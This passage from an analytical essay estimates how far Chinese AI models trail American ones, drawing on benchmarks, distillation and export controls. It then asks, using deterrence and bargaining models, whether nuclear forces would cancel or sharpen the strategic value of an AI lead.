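| All capability tests combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

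AISI considers its long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

It is unclear whether the lead in hacking is widening or shrinking, too. AISI's measure of the lag fell from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. But AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used different tests, so this may not mean that the gap has widened again.

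CAISI has a reason to find American models ahead, since it describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But the British institute and Epoch AI, a nonprofit, estimate lags of similar length.

### How tests can mislead

A test stops distinguishing models once they all do well on it. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's assessment with the best score among three American models: Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

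| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Attacking a browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The models' scores are close in the first two rows because the questions have become too easy, so those rows don't show that China has caught up. An average that includes many such tests makes the gap look smaller than it is.

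Rankings based on people's votes can also understate a lead. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, in a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. The best models have Elo ratings of around 1,500, so the lead is about 40 points, and voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time. They may see little difference between two good answers to an ordinary question even if one model is much better at hard ones.

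Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI says this can make its index overestimate some models, and it has some evidence that open-weight developers do it more. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. But PortBench is also harder than the public coding test, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from tuning.

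Other errors make the lead look larger than it is. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI measured the American models' full abilities by turning off some safeguards that ordinary customers cannot turn off.

Public comparisons can also miss models that developers have not widely released. Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public results, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. CAISI, which was able to test it, found that it scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test, it led GPT-5.5 by only about two points. A comparison limited to widely available models would therefore have missed a large lead in hacking but only a small one in this kind of programming. Chinese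 developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those.

### How advantages leak

Developers with much less compute have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) combined. If compute for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 17 to 20 months to reach what the leader has now. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only three to seven months behind the leaders. Spending is only a rough guide to how much compute goes into any one model, but Z.ai seems to have made up for about a year of missing compute in other ways.

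Individual models give the same impression. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, general progress over those months would explain less than a twofold difference. The rest could come from copying, tuning to tests, Moonshot's own ideas, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

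Developers can catch up most easily by using published research. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, so others could use the method. Secrecy protects a lead only partly. OpenAI had not explained how it trained its first reasoning model, but other developers learned from the model's success that the approach was worth trying.

A follower can also learn directly from a rival's model through **distillation**, in which it sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times for this purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American developers have a commercial interest in making such accusations, and nobody has measured how much distillation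 shortens the lag.

Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead, because a model that only imitates another's answers is unlikely to become much better than the original. It also works only for abilities that the original model will display. In a joint test by the two government institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer distilling their models would get few good answers to train on. But this is a single test with 41 tasks, and CAISI warns that this makes its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability less certain than its other estimates.

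People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead. American companies often hire from one another, which helps to explain why their AI capabilities are so close. Fewer researchers move from American companies to Chinese ones, but some secrets reach them illegally. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit Chinese companies.

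Followers can reach the leader's old level without a data center like the leader's, because better chips and methods have made that level cheaper to reach. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Money and export controls

Capital and compute favor the leader. A richer company can run more experiments and pay for larger training runs. It can also afford to keep a model in-house for a while, which prevents rivals from copying it.

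Governments can also widen a gap by restricting exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China about 15 percent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money had never been one.

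Yet the lag in months has not clearly grown under the controls. It was longest in early 2024, and the estimates for 2026 are mostly shorter. This could mean the controls had little effect, but there are other explanations.

First, chips have reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that smuggled chips may have provided about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The rules have also changed repeatedly. Nvidia sold China weaker chips designed to comply with them. The United States banned sales of one, the H800, in October 2023, but DeepSeek still used H800s to train its V3 model the next year. Washington blocked another, the H20, in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. Developers keep using the chips they already have, so a new restriction may take years to have its full effect.

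The controls may also have kept the gap from closing. Chinese developers might have caught up by now if they'd had all the chips they wanted, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The calculation for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute suggests that chips matter, since that developer needed other advantages to make up for the shortage.

Finally, test scores may be the wrong measure of a lead, since they don't show how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run. Models that need less compute can make up for part of a chip shortage. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although prices may not reflect how much compute each model uses.

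### Will small models catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a huge advantage in compute will eventually bring little advantage in capability. They call models trained on a limited budget "meek".

The argument starts from diminishing returns to compute. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its prediction error falls as developers use more compute. But each further reduction takes many times more compute than the last, and part of the error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly.

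Suppose every hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error. The leader starts with 100 times the follower's compute. In each period, the leader's compute grows 10,000-fold and the follower's grows 100-fold.

| Period | Follower's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 | 8 |

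By the end, the leader has a million times the follower's compute, but the gap in error has shrunk by more than half. The gap must shrink eventually because it cannot exceed the follower's own avoidable error. The ratio of the errors rises, however, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's level grows from one period to three. The gap in error can therefore shrink while the follower keeps falling further behind in time.

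The argument assumes that the training goal remains predicting text of a fixed kind. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, and the returns to that may diminish faster or slower. The argument also assumes that prediction error is a good guide to useful ability, which the three authors defend with evidence from benchmarks. Finally, it assumes that the follower keeps gaining effective compute through cheaper chips and better methods. If a leader used its own AI to find better methods and kept them secret, the follower's gains could slow.

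Small differences in error rates can also matter a great deal in long tasks. A model with a 1 percent chance of failing at each step will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, while one with a 0.1 percent chance will complete it about 90 percent of the time. If both later become ten times more reliable, their success rates will be about 90 and 99 percent, so the follower nearly catches up on that task. But by then the leader may be competing on 1,000-step tasks, where the success rates are again about 37 and 90 percent. Gundlach and his coauthors' conclusion is well supported for tasks of a fixed length, such as drafting a contract. It is less reassuring for a contest like hacking, where an attacker who gets better also makes the defender's job harder.

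### What a steady lag means

Whether the American lead on ExploitBench grew or shrank depends on how it is measured. GLM-5.2 was about 36 percentage points behind the best American model in CAISI's first test, and Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the American average in the later one, so the gap in points grew. The ratio of the American score to the Chinese score fell from 2.7 to 2.4. But the American advantage in odds, which CAISI uses for its overall comparisons, rose from about 4.9-fold to 6.7-fold. The comparison between tests is rough because the first uses a single American model and the second uses an average of several.

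Measuring the lag avoids this problem, but relative strength can change even when the lag is steady. The index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals a gap of 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. But the measured gap for open-weight models grew only from 7 points to 8, so faster progress has not widened it much so far.

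There is little evidence that AI leads are already strongly cumulative. Competition among American companies is the best test, because no export controls separate them. If being ahead had helped OpenAI improve faster than rivals could imitate it, its long lead with GPT-4 should have grown. Instead, rivals caught up, and they have needed less time to match later models. The same may not be true between states, because a country might keep its secrets better than a company whose staff can join a competitor.

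A lengthening lag between the United States and China would be hard to interpret, because the controls might be the cause. A steady lag is also ambiguous. Chinese developers may be advancing independently, or they may depend on American models that they can study and copy. In the second case, the lag could lengthen quickly if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Kimi K3's poor result on a skill that American developers restrict is weak evidence of such dependence, since it is only one test. Results on more skills that developers restrict would help distinguish the two explanations.

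A follower can also be dangerous while it is behind. GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by 6 to 7 months in hacking, but Epoch AI reports that it turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to repair weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can get a comparable open-weight model.

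## Do secure nuclear forces cancel the advantage an AI lead would bring?

A state that trails in technology may still be able to destroy a rival's cities. If it could do so even after a surprise attack, it has a secure second strike. Its rival can then grow much richer and better armed and still be unable to conquer it without suffering unacceptable destruction.

Secure nuclear forces could keep an AI lead from being cumulative. In the stake-multiplier example, a 10-unit prize was worth 100 units at *k* = 0.9 because each gain helped the winner take something more. If nuclear weapons put everything beyond the first prize out of reach, *k* falls to zero and the prize is worth only 10. The leader's wealth might still compound at home, but it would no longer bring control over other nuclear powers.

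### Fearon's argument

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects AGI to have many military uses but doubts that it would help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed war less because of their destructive power than because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. This means a country that has lost every battle can still destroy the winner's cities.

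A small country can therefore be safe from a large one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a determined major power could have overthrown such a state unless another major power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it can neither invade safely nor make the Kim government stop building weapons.

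North Korea is an imperfect example, because it survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Russia may be a better example. The political scientist Sam Winter-Levy estimates that its economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's. Yet after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent weapons but no troops, and President Biden said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

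Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in such a war, and the stronger state values a disputed province at 10 units and the weaker state at 50. The stronger state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent to get the province, and the weaker state up to 5 percent. These limits would stay the same if the stronger state doubled its army.

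The auction can still end in disaster if both sides care a great deal and keep raising their bids. Fearon names Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where the risk was or is real.

A state could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. He admits his argument would fail if AGI could do anything at all, such as control the minds of foreign leaders, but he thinks even superintelligence would have some limits. For example, if a general privately flips a coin to choose where to attack, no computer outside the room has the information to predict the result.

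### Could AI find every weapon?

Strategists call an attack that destroys an entire nuclear arsenal a splendid first strike. The table shows the chance of success if the attacker has to destroy 10 or 100 separate launchers or submarines.

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
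| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one flaw in the tracking system could save many launchers, and one breakthrough could expose them all. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike against the real targets, so it would have little basis for judging which row applies. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no real-world test.

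The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. Such a strike would destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. To find the hidden ones, a state has to combine readings from satellites, sonar and other sensors into one picture, which is what sensor fusion means.

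If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up their reports. With twenty objects, there are more than 10^36. A defender can therefore make matching much harder at little cost by adding decoys. However, a computer doesn't have to try every combination, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Missing information is a more durable obstacle, because computing can't recover what the sensors didn't detect.

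Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar but more cautious conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, Winter-Levy said he might not go as far as Geist, who claims the problem is unsolvable. He and Lalwani think it is very hard and that defenders have many ways to make it harder.

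Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are often quieter than the ocean around them. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither detected the other. AI could combine faint sounds with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, and underwater drones could follow a submarine after other sensors had found it. But a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Missing one submarine could be catastrophic, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

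AI is likely to help more with finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and computers can learn to recognize the trucks from photographs of military parades. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so it would not need an exact position.

Simple measures can make that area much bigger. If a truck drives at 40 kilometers an hour for 15 minutes after a satellite last detected it, it could be on any road it can reach within a circle of about 314 square kilometers. Doubling its speed quadruples the circle's area. The defender can also hang netting over roads and build decoy trucks. Lalwani notes that none of this requires advanced AI.

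### Command systems and missile defense

An attacker could also try to stop the surviving weapons from launching. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way AI could threaten command systems, though he finds that danger hard to assess. AI has improved quickly at hacking, and a successful intrusion might delay retaliation long enough for other forces to find the missiles.

A delay alone would not disarm the victim, who could eventually repair the system or send orders another way. The American command network includes more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

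States can also disconnect their most important equipment from outside networks and use paper code tables. Fearon concedes that he doesn't know what could stop an AI that learned to blackmail or brainwash the people who run the system. An attacker can test ordinary malware only on a copy of a secret network, and a state that discovers the malware may think an attack has begun.

Missile defense has to cope with hundreds of warheads arriving at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour of launch. AI could help tell warheads from decoys. But Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says the system would not stop Russia's.

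Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory in advance. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases with drones it had hidden in trucks deep inside Russia, so smuggling weapons into an enemy's territory is possible even during a war.

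### Why the stalemate could end

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a first strike has been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. The leader in AI could then afford satellites that watch every ocean, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

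His argument depends on the **cost-exchange ratio**, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defense loses the spending contest. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defense wins.

But that example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile, and cheap decoys would still favor the side with the missiles.

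Even a tenfold reduction in cost is ambitious. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from materials, components and factory work. He argues that components would get cheaper too, because much of their price covers design and testing. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

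Faster science could matter more than cheaper hardware. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, sensors would be as good as people would otherwise have expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one entered service, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what the Navy had expected that submarine to face when it retired.

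This is a thought experiment, and the paper gives no evidence that sensing will speed up that much. Better sensors also have to be manufactured and installed across an ocean. If the submarine's owner had similar AI, it could make the submarine quieter. But the mismatch in the example is real, since a navy designs a submarine decades before retiring it and can't rebuild the hull every time detection improves.

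The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned about fragile deterrence long before today's AI. In 2006 they calculated that an American surprise attack might destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that accurate missiles were making hardened silos less safe and that better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they renewed their warning 17 years after the first. In their view, states have to maintain a nuclear stalemate and can lose it.

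Accuracy also affects leaders' willingness to strike. A warhead that lands within meters of a silo can be much smaller and produce much less fallout. Pimpale suggests that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken one of the main moral restraints on nuclear war. In this estimate, he assumes that the strike succeeds and the victim does not retaliate.

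American leaders never acted on the opportunity that Lieber and Press described in 2006. They may have distrusted such calculations, or had no reason to start a nuclear war even with good odds. But Russia and China had reason to take the warning seriously. The US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

### How much damage is too much?

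A splendid first strike has to destroy a rival's entire arsenal, but a state with an AI lead might settle for destroying most of it. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars and American planners over whether this would be worthwhile. Most of the scholars think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is pointless if the rest can still devastate the attacker. The planners have long tried to limit the damage they might suffer, and they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

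Damage limitation would let the stronger state press much harder, even if it could not disarm its rival. In the earlier example, the stronger state would accept up to a 1 percent risk of war for a province worth 10 units, because it would lose 1,000 units in a war. If better tracking and missile defense cut that loss to 200, it would accept up to 5 percent, the same as its rival.

This weakens Fearon's conclusion more than the prospect of a splendid first strike does. The leading state would still have no safe way to invade, but its AI lead could give it better terms in a crisis. How much better those terms were would depend on whether its leaders trusted the estimate of 200. If one extra submarine survived, the true cost might still be 1,000.

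Small arsenals are the most vulnerable to a rival with an AI lead. North Korea, Fearon's main example, has far fewer weapons than Russia and few good places to hide them at sea. An AI lead that made no difference against Russia might reduce the damage North Korea could do to the United States, though perhaps not the damage it could do to Seoul.

### How quickly can defenders respond?

The defender has countermeasures for each threat, but some take much longer than others. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar military projects have taken.

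| Threat | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Better tracking of submarines | Keep them in defended home waters and use decoys: weeks to months | Build quieter submarines: ten years or more |
| Better tracking of mobile launchers | Hang netting and move them more often: days to weeks | Build more launchers and decoys: months to years |
| Intrusion into command systems | Fix known flaws and disconnect networks: days to months | Replace old systems: ten years or more |
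| Better missile defense | Add decoys to existing missiles: months to years | Develop another means of delivery: ten years or more |

Russia's Poseidon torpedo is an example of a slow response. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, and Russia announced Poseidon in 2018.

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. Large construction projects give the rival time to adapt, because it can watch the leader launch satellites and deploy interceptors. But the leader could install a better program for analyzing satellite images on existing computers without alerting the rival, which might then keep using a hiding place that no longer worked.

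Such periods have happened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never gained the ability to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once. Very fast AI progress could open a wider gap, although a military would still need time to test a new system and plan around it.

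A defender that fears it will be too slow may let junior officers launch missiles without orders, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either step makes a first strike less attractive to an enemy but an accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. An arsenal can therefore keep deterring an attack while the arms race becomes more expensive and dangerous.

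### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's survival or core territory is at stake. When the stakes are smaller, an opponent may doubt that any government would risk its own cities. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that great powers care about many things beyond their core interests, and that nuclear weapons don't guarantee peace in disputes over those things.

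*Disputed territory* is one of them. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. A state with better drones and targeting might win a fight like that before either side seriously considered using nuclear weapons. It could also make a series of small land seizures, much like those Altman studied. Still, Fearon thinks AGI would probably favor the defender in conventional war once both sides had it, because an attacker has to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons.

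Nuclear weapons do not even deter every attack on a nuclear state's own soil. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months from August 2024. It also attacked Russia's strategic bombers. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long said such an attack could bring a nuclear response. These attacks hurt Russia without threatening its survival, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

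Allies depend on another country's willingness to take risks for them. In 1961, the French president Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear arsenal partly because he doubted that it would. A state with an AI lead might hope to frighten a rival's allies into neutrality without attacking the rival.

Nuclear weapons do almost nothing to protect a country's markets. If the leading country's AI companies took a rival's customers around the world, the rival could not credibly threaten to destroy cities over the lost sales. Its share of world output could fall for decades without any single event that justified a nuclear threat. A lead in AI could therefore keep compounding through trade and investment even if conquest were impossible.

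*Political cohesion* can fail too. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991, but they could not restore its people's loyalty or repair its economy. Fearon worries that AGI will help states and small groups spread distrust in other societies. He expects more division and doubts that anyone could use AGI to unite a foreign public behind a chosen message. Division could weaken a rival, but the leading state's own public would be exposed to the same methods.

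### States without arsenals

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The more than 180 other members of the United Nations have to rely on their own conventional forces, on allies, or on their neighbors' restraint.

An AI lead could be considerably more cumulative against these countries. The leader might defeat one quickly and use its factories, minerals or bases to put pressure on the next. In 2020, Azerbaijan used drones effectively against Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh and recaptured much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

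Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced militaries and those that fail to adopt it, but he gives three reasons why conquest would stay difficult. First, opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by jamming drones and hanging nets to stop them. Second, a drone army needs constant replacements, so its advantage would depend on how quickly factories could supply them. Third, military victory does not bring political control. The United States easily overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted on either country.

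Liberman's evidence suggests that a more ruthless occupier might do better, especially in a rich country. AI could also make it cheaper to watch a hostile population. The leader's most serious obstacle might then be another nuclear power that considered the victim important enough to defend. Taiwan is the clearest example because it has valuable chip plants but no nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much risk the United States or China would accept over it.

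If AI made conventional armies less reliable protection, more vulnerable states might also decide to build their own nuclear weapons to deter attack. That would limit what the AI leader could conquer, but more governments would then have nuclear weapons, and some would have little experience of keeping them safe.

### When leaders are wrong about the technology

A government may believe that someone can carry out a disarming strike even if nobody can. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection as Fearon's chapter that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe and expect about AI than on what it can do.

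Either side could overestimate the leader's AI. The leader's advisers might report that an AI system had located all of a rival's weapons when it had missed a few or mistaken decoys for real ones. The weaker state seems more likely to make this mistake, because it can't inspect its rival's software and has to guess what the software can do. In a crisis, it might launch early for fear of losing its weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch.

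In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. From 1981 the KGB, their intelligence service, ran an operation called RYaN to look for signs of preparation. It told officers abroad to report signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. The United States was not planning such an attack, but even officers who doubted the theory had to file reports, which made the danger look more real in Moscow.

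Fears about AI would be harder to dispel than fears about missile numbers, because a government can show inspectors how many missiles it has but can't easily prove that none of its programs can find a rival's submarines. Mueller therefore advises that if the rival of a state that leads in AI already feels insecure, the leading state should not exaggerate what AGI could do. He adds that governments have limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong incentives to make them to attract investors.

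## Would a state that expects to fall behind for good attack first?

If a rival's lead grows by itself, a state gets relatively weaker each year it waits. It may then consider a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. But a war would hurt the rival too, so the rival has good reason to offer the weaker state concessions to avoid one. A theory of preventive war has to explain why the two can't agree on a settlement.

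### The commitment problem

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting destroys lives and wealth, some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off than a war. They may fail to reach it because of the **commitment problem**. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no higher authority can hold it to a bargain it made when it was weaker. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war for this reason even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is.

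In a simple version of the argument, two states divide a prize that yields 1 unit per period. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* today, but only *p* − *Δ* from the next period on. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*, and a unit in the next period is worth *δ* of a unit today. The rising state proposes how to divide the prize and never offers more than it needs to prevent a war.

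Let *p* be 0.6, *δ* 0.9 and *c* 0.5. The prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so attacking today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the declining state. Suppose its chance of winning will drop to 0.4 next period. A war then would be worth only 3.5 to it, so the rising state will offer it no more than that. Today the rising state can offer at most this period's whole unit. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is less than 5.5, so the declining state attacks.

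Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 0.55 units per period forever. That would be worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to the rising one, which could expect only 4 from a war, even before subtracting its losses from fighting. But after one period, the rising state could cut this to 0.35 units, and the declining state would do no better by fighting. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the deal.

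As long as a later war would still be worth something to it, the declining state attacks if

*Δ* > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p* + (1 − *δ*)*c*)/*δ*

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.05, so the state attacks if its chance of winning would fall by more than five percentage points.

The threshold also depends on how strong the declining state is now. It is about 0.07 if the state has a 40 percent chance of winning today, but less than 0.02 if it has a 90 percent chance. A dominant state already gets most of the prize, so its rival has little more to offer it in return for not attacking now.

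### When war costs more than the prize

In this example, war costs only half of what the prize yields in a single period. If war costs 20 instead, attacking is worth 6 − 20 = −14. The declining state would do better to give up the whole prize and get 0, so no shift in power would justify an attack. (Putting 20 into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.27, but the formula no longer applies because a later war would be worth less than nothing.) A war this costly is probably the more realistic case for a state facing a nuclear-armed rival whose weapons would survive the attack.

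But the result assumes the rival can do nothing worse than take the prize. Suppose the declining state expects the rival to destroy it, and values that outcome at −20, counted from the next period. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. Attacking is worth −14, so the state attacks even though it expects the war to be a disaster.

The state has to be very confident of that prediction, though. If it thinks destruction has probability *q* and otherwise expects to lose the whole prize, waiting is worth 1 − 18*q*. Attacking is better only if *q* is above about 83 percent.

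A limited strike could seem much more attractive. Suppose it has an even chance of stopping the rival's rise, which would leave the declining state with 0.6 units per period, and an even chance of leading to the full war. On average, the strike is worth half of 6 plus half of −14, or −4. The state would prefer the strike to waiting if *q* were above about 28 percent. A government that would never start a war on purpose might therefore risk one with an attack it hoped to keep small.

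### Gradual and abrupt shifts

The shifts in power discussed so far happen on their own. If resources are cumulative, a concession can also cause a shift, because whatever the weaker state gives up helps its rival demand more. Fearon studied this case in *Bargaining over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using examples such as strategic territory. He found that the states can avoid war if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. The declining state then gives way gradually, because no single concession is worth a war. It may fight if one concession would change the odds abruptly.

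The simple model gives the same result. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If it falls in one step, the rising state would have to hand over 3.25 units at once to prevent a war, but the prize yields only 1, so war breaks out. If it falls in ten steps of 0.03, the rising state can prevent war by giving up 0.82 units in the first period and less in each later one.

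Compounding gains raise the stakes, but they need not make a declining state attack if they come slowly enough for the two sides to keep adjusting their bargain. This is an important qualification to Van Evera's hypothesis. Even if peace holds, the weaker state can end up with very little.

Pruet and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. They imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind and must choose between attacking the leader's AI and waiting. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the country that is behind may expect to lose less by attacking. They add that a government is less likely to escalate if it thinks it has time to respond.

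They also describe a case in between, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good at a few things, such as hacking. The danger would depend on what those things are, since a sudden improvement at finding submarines could alarm every nuclear power, while one in mathematics might alarm nobody.

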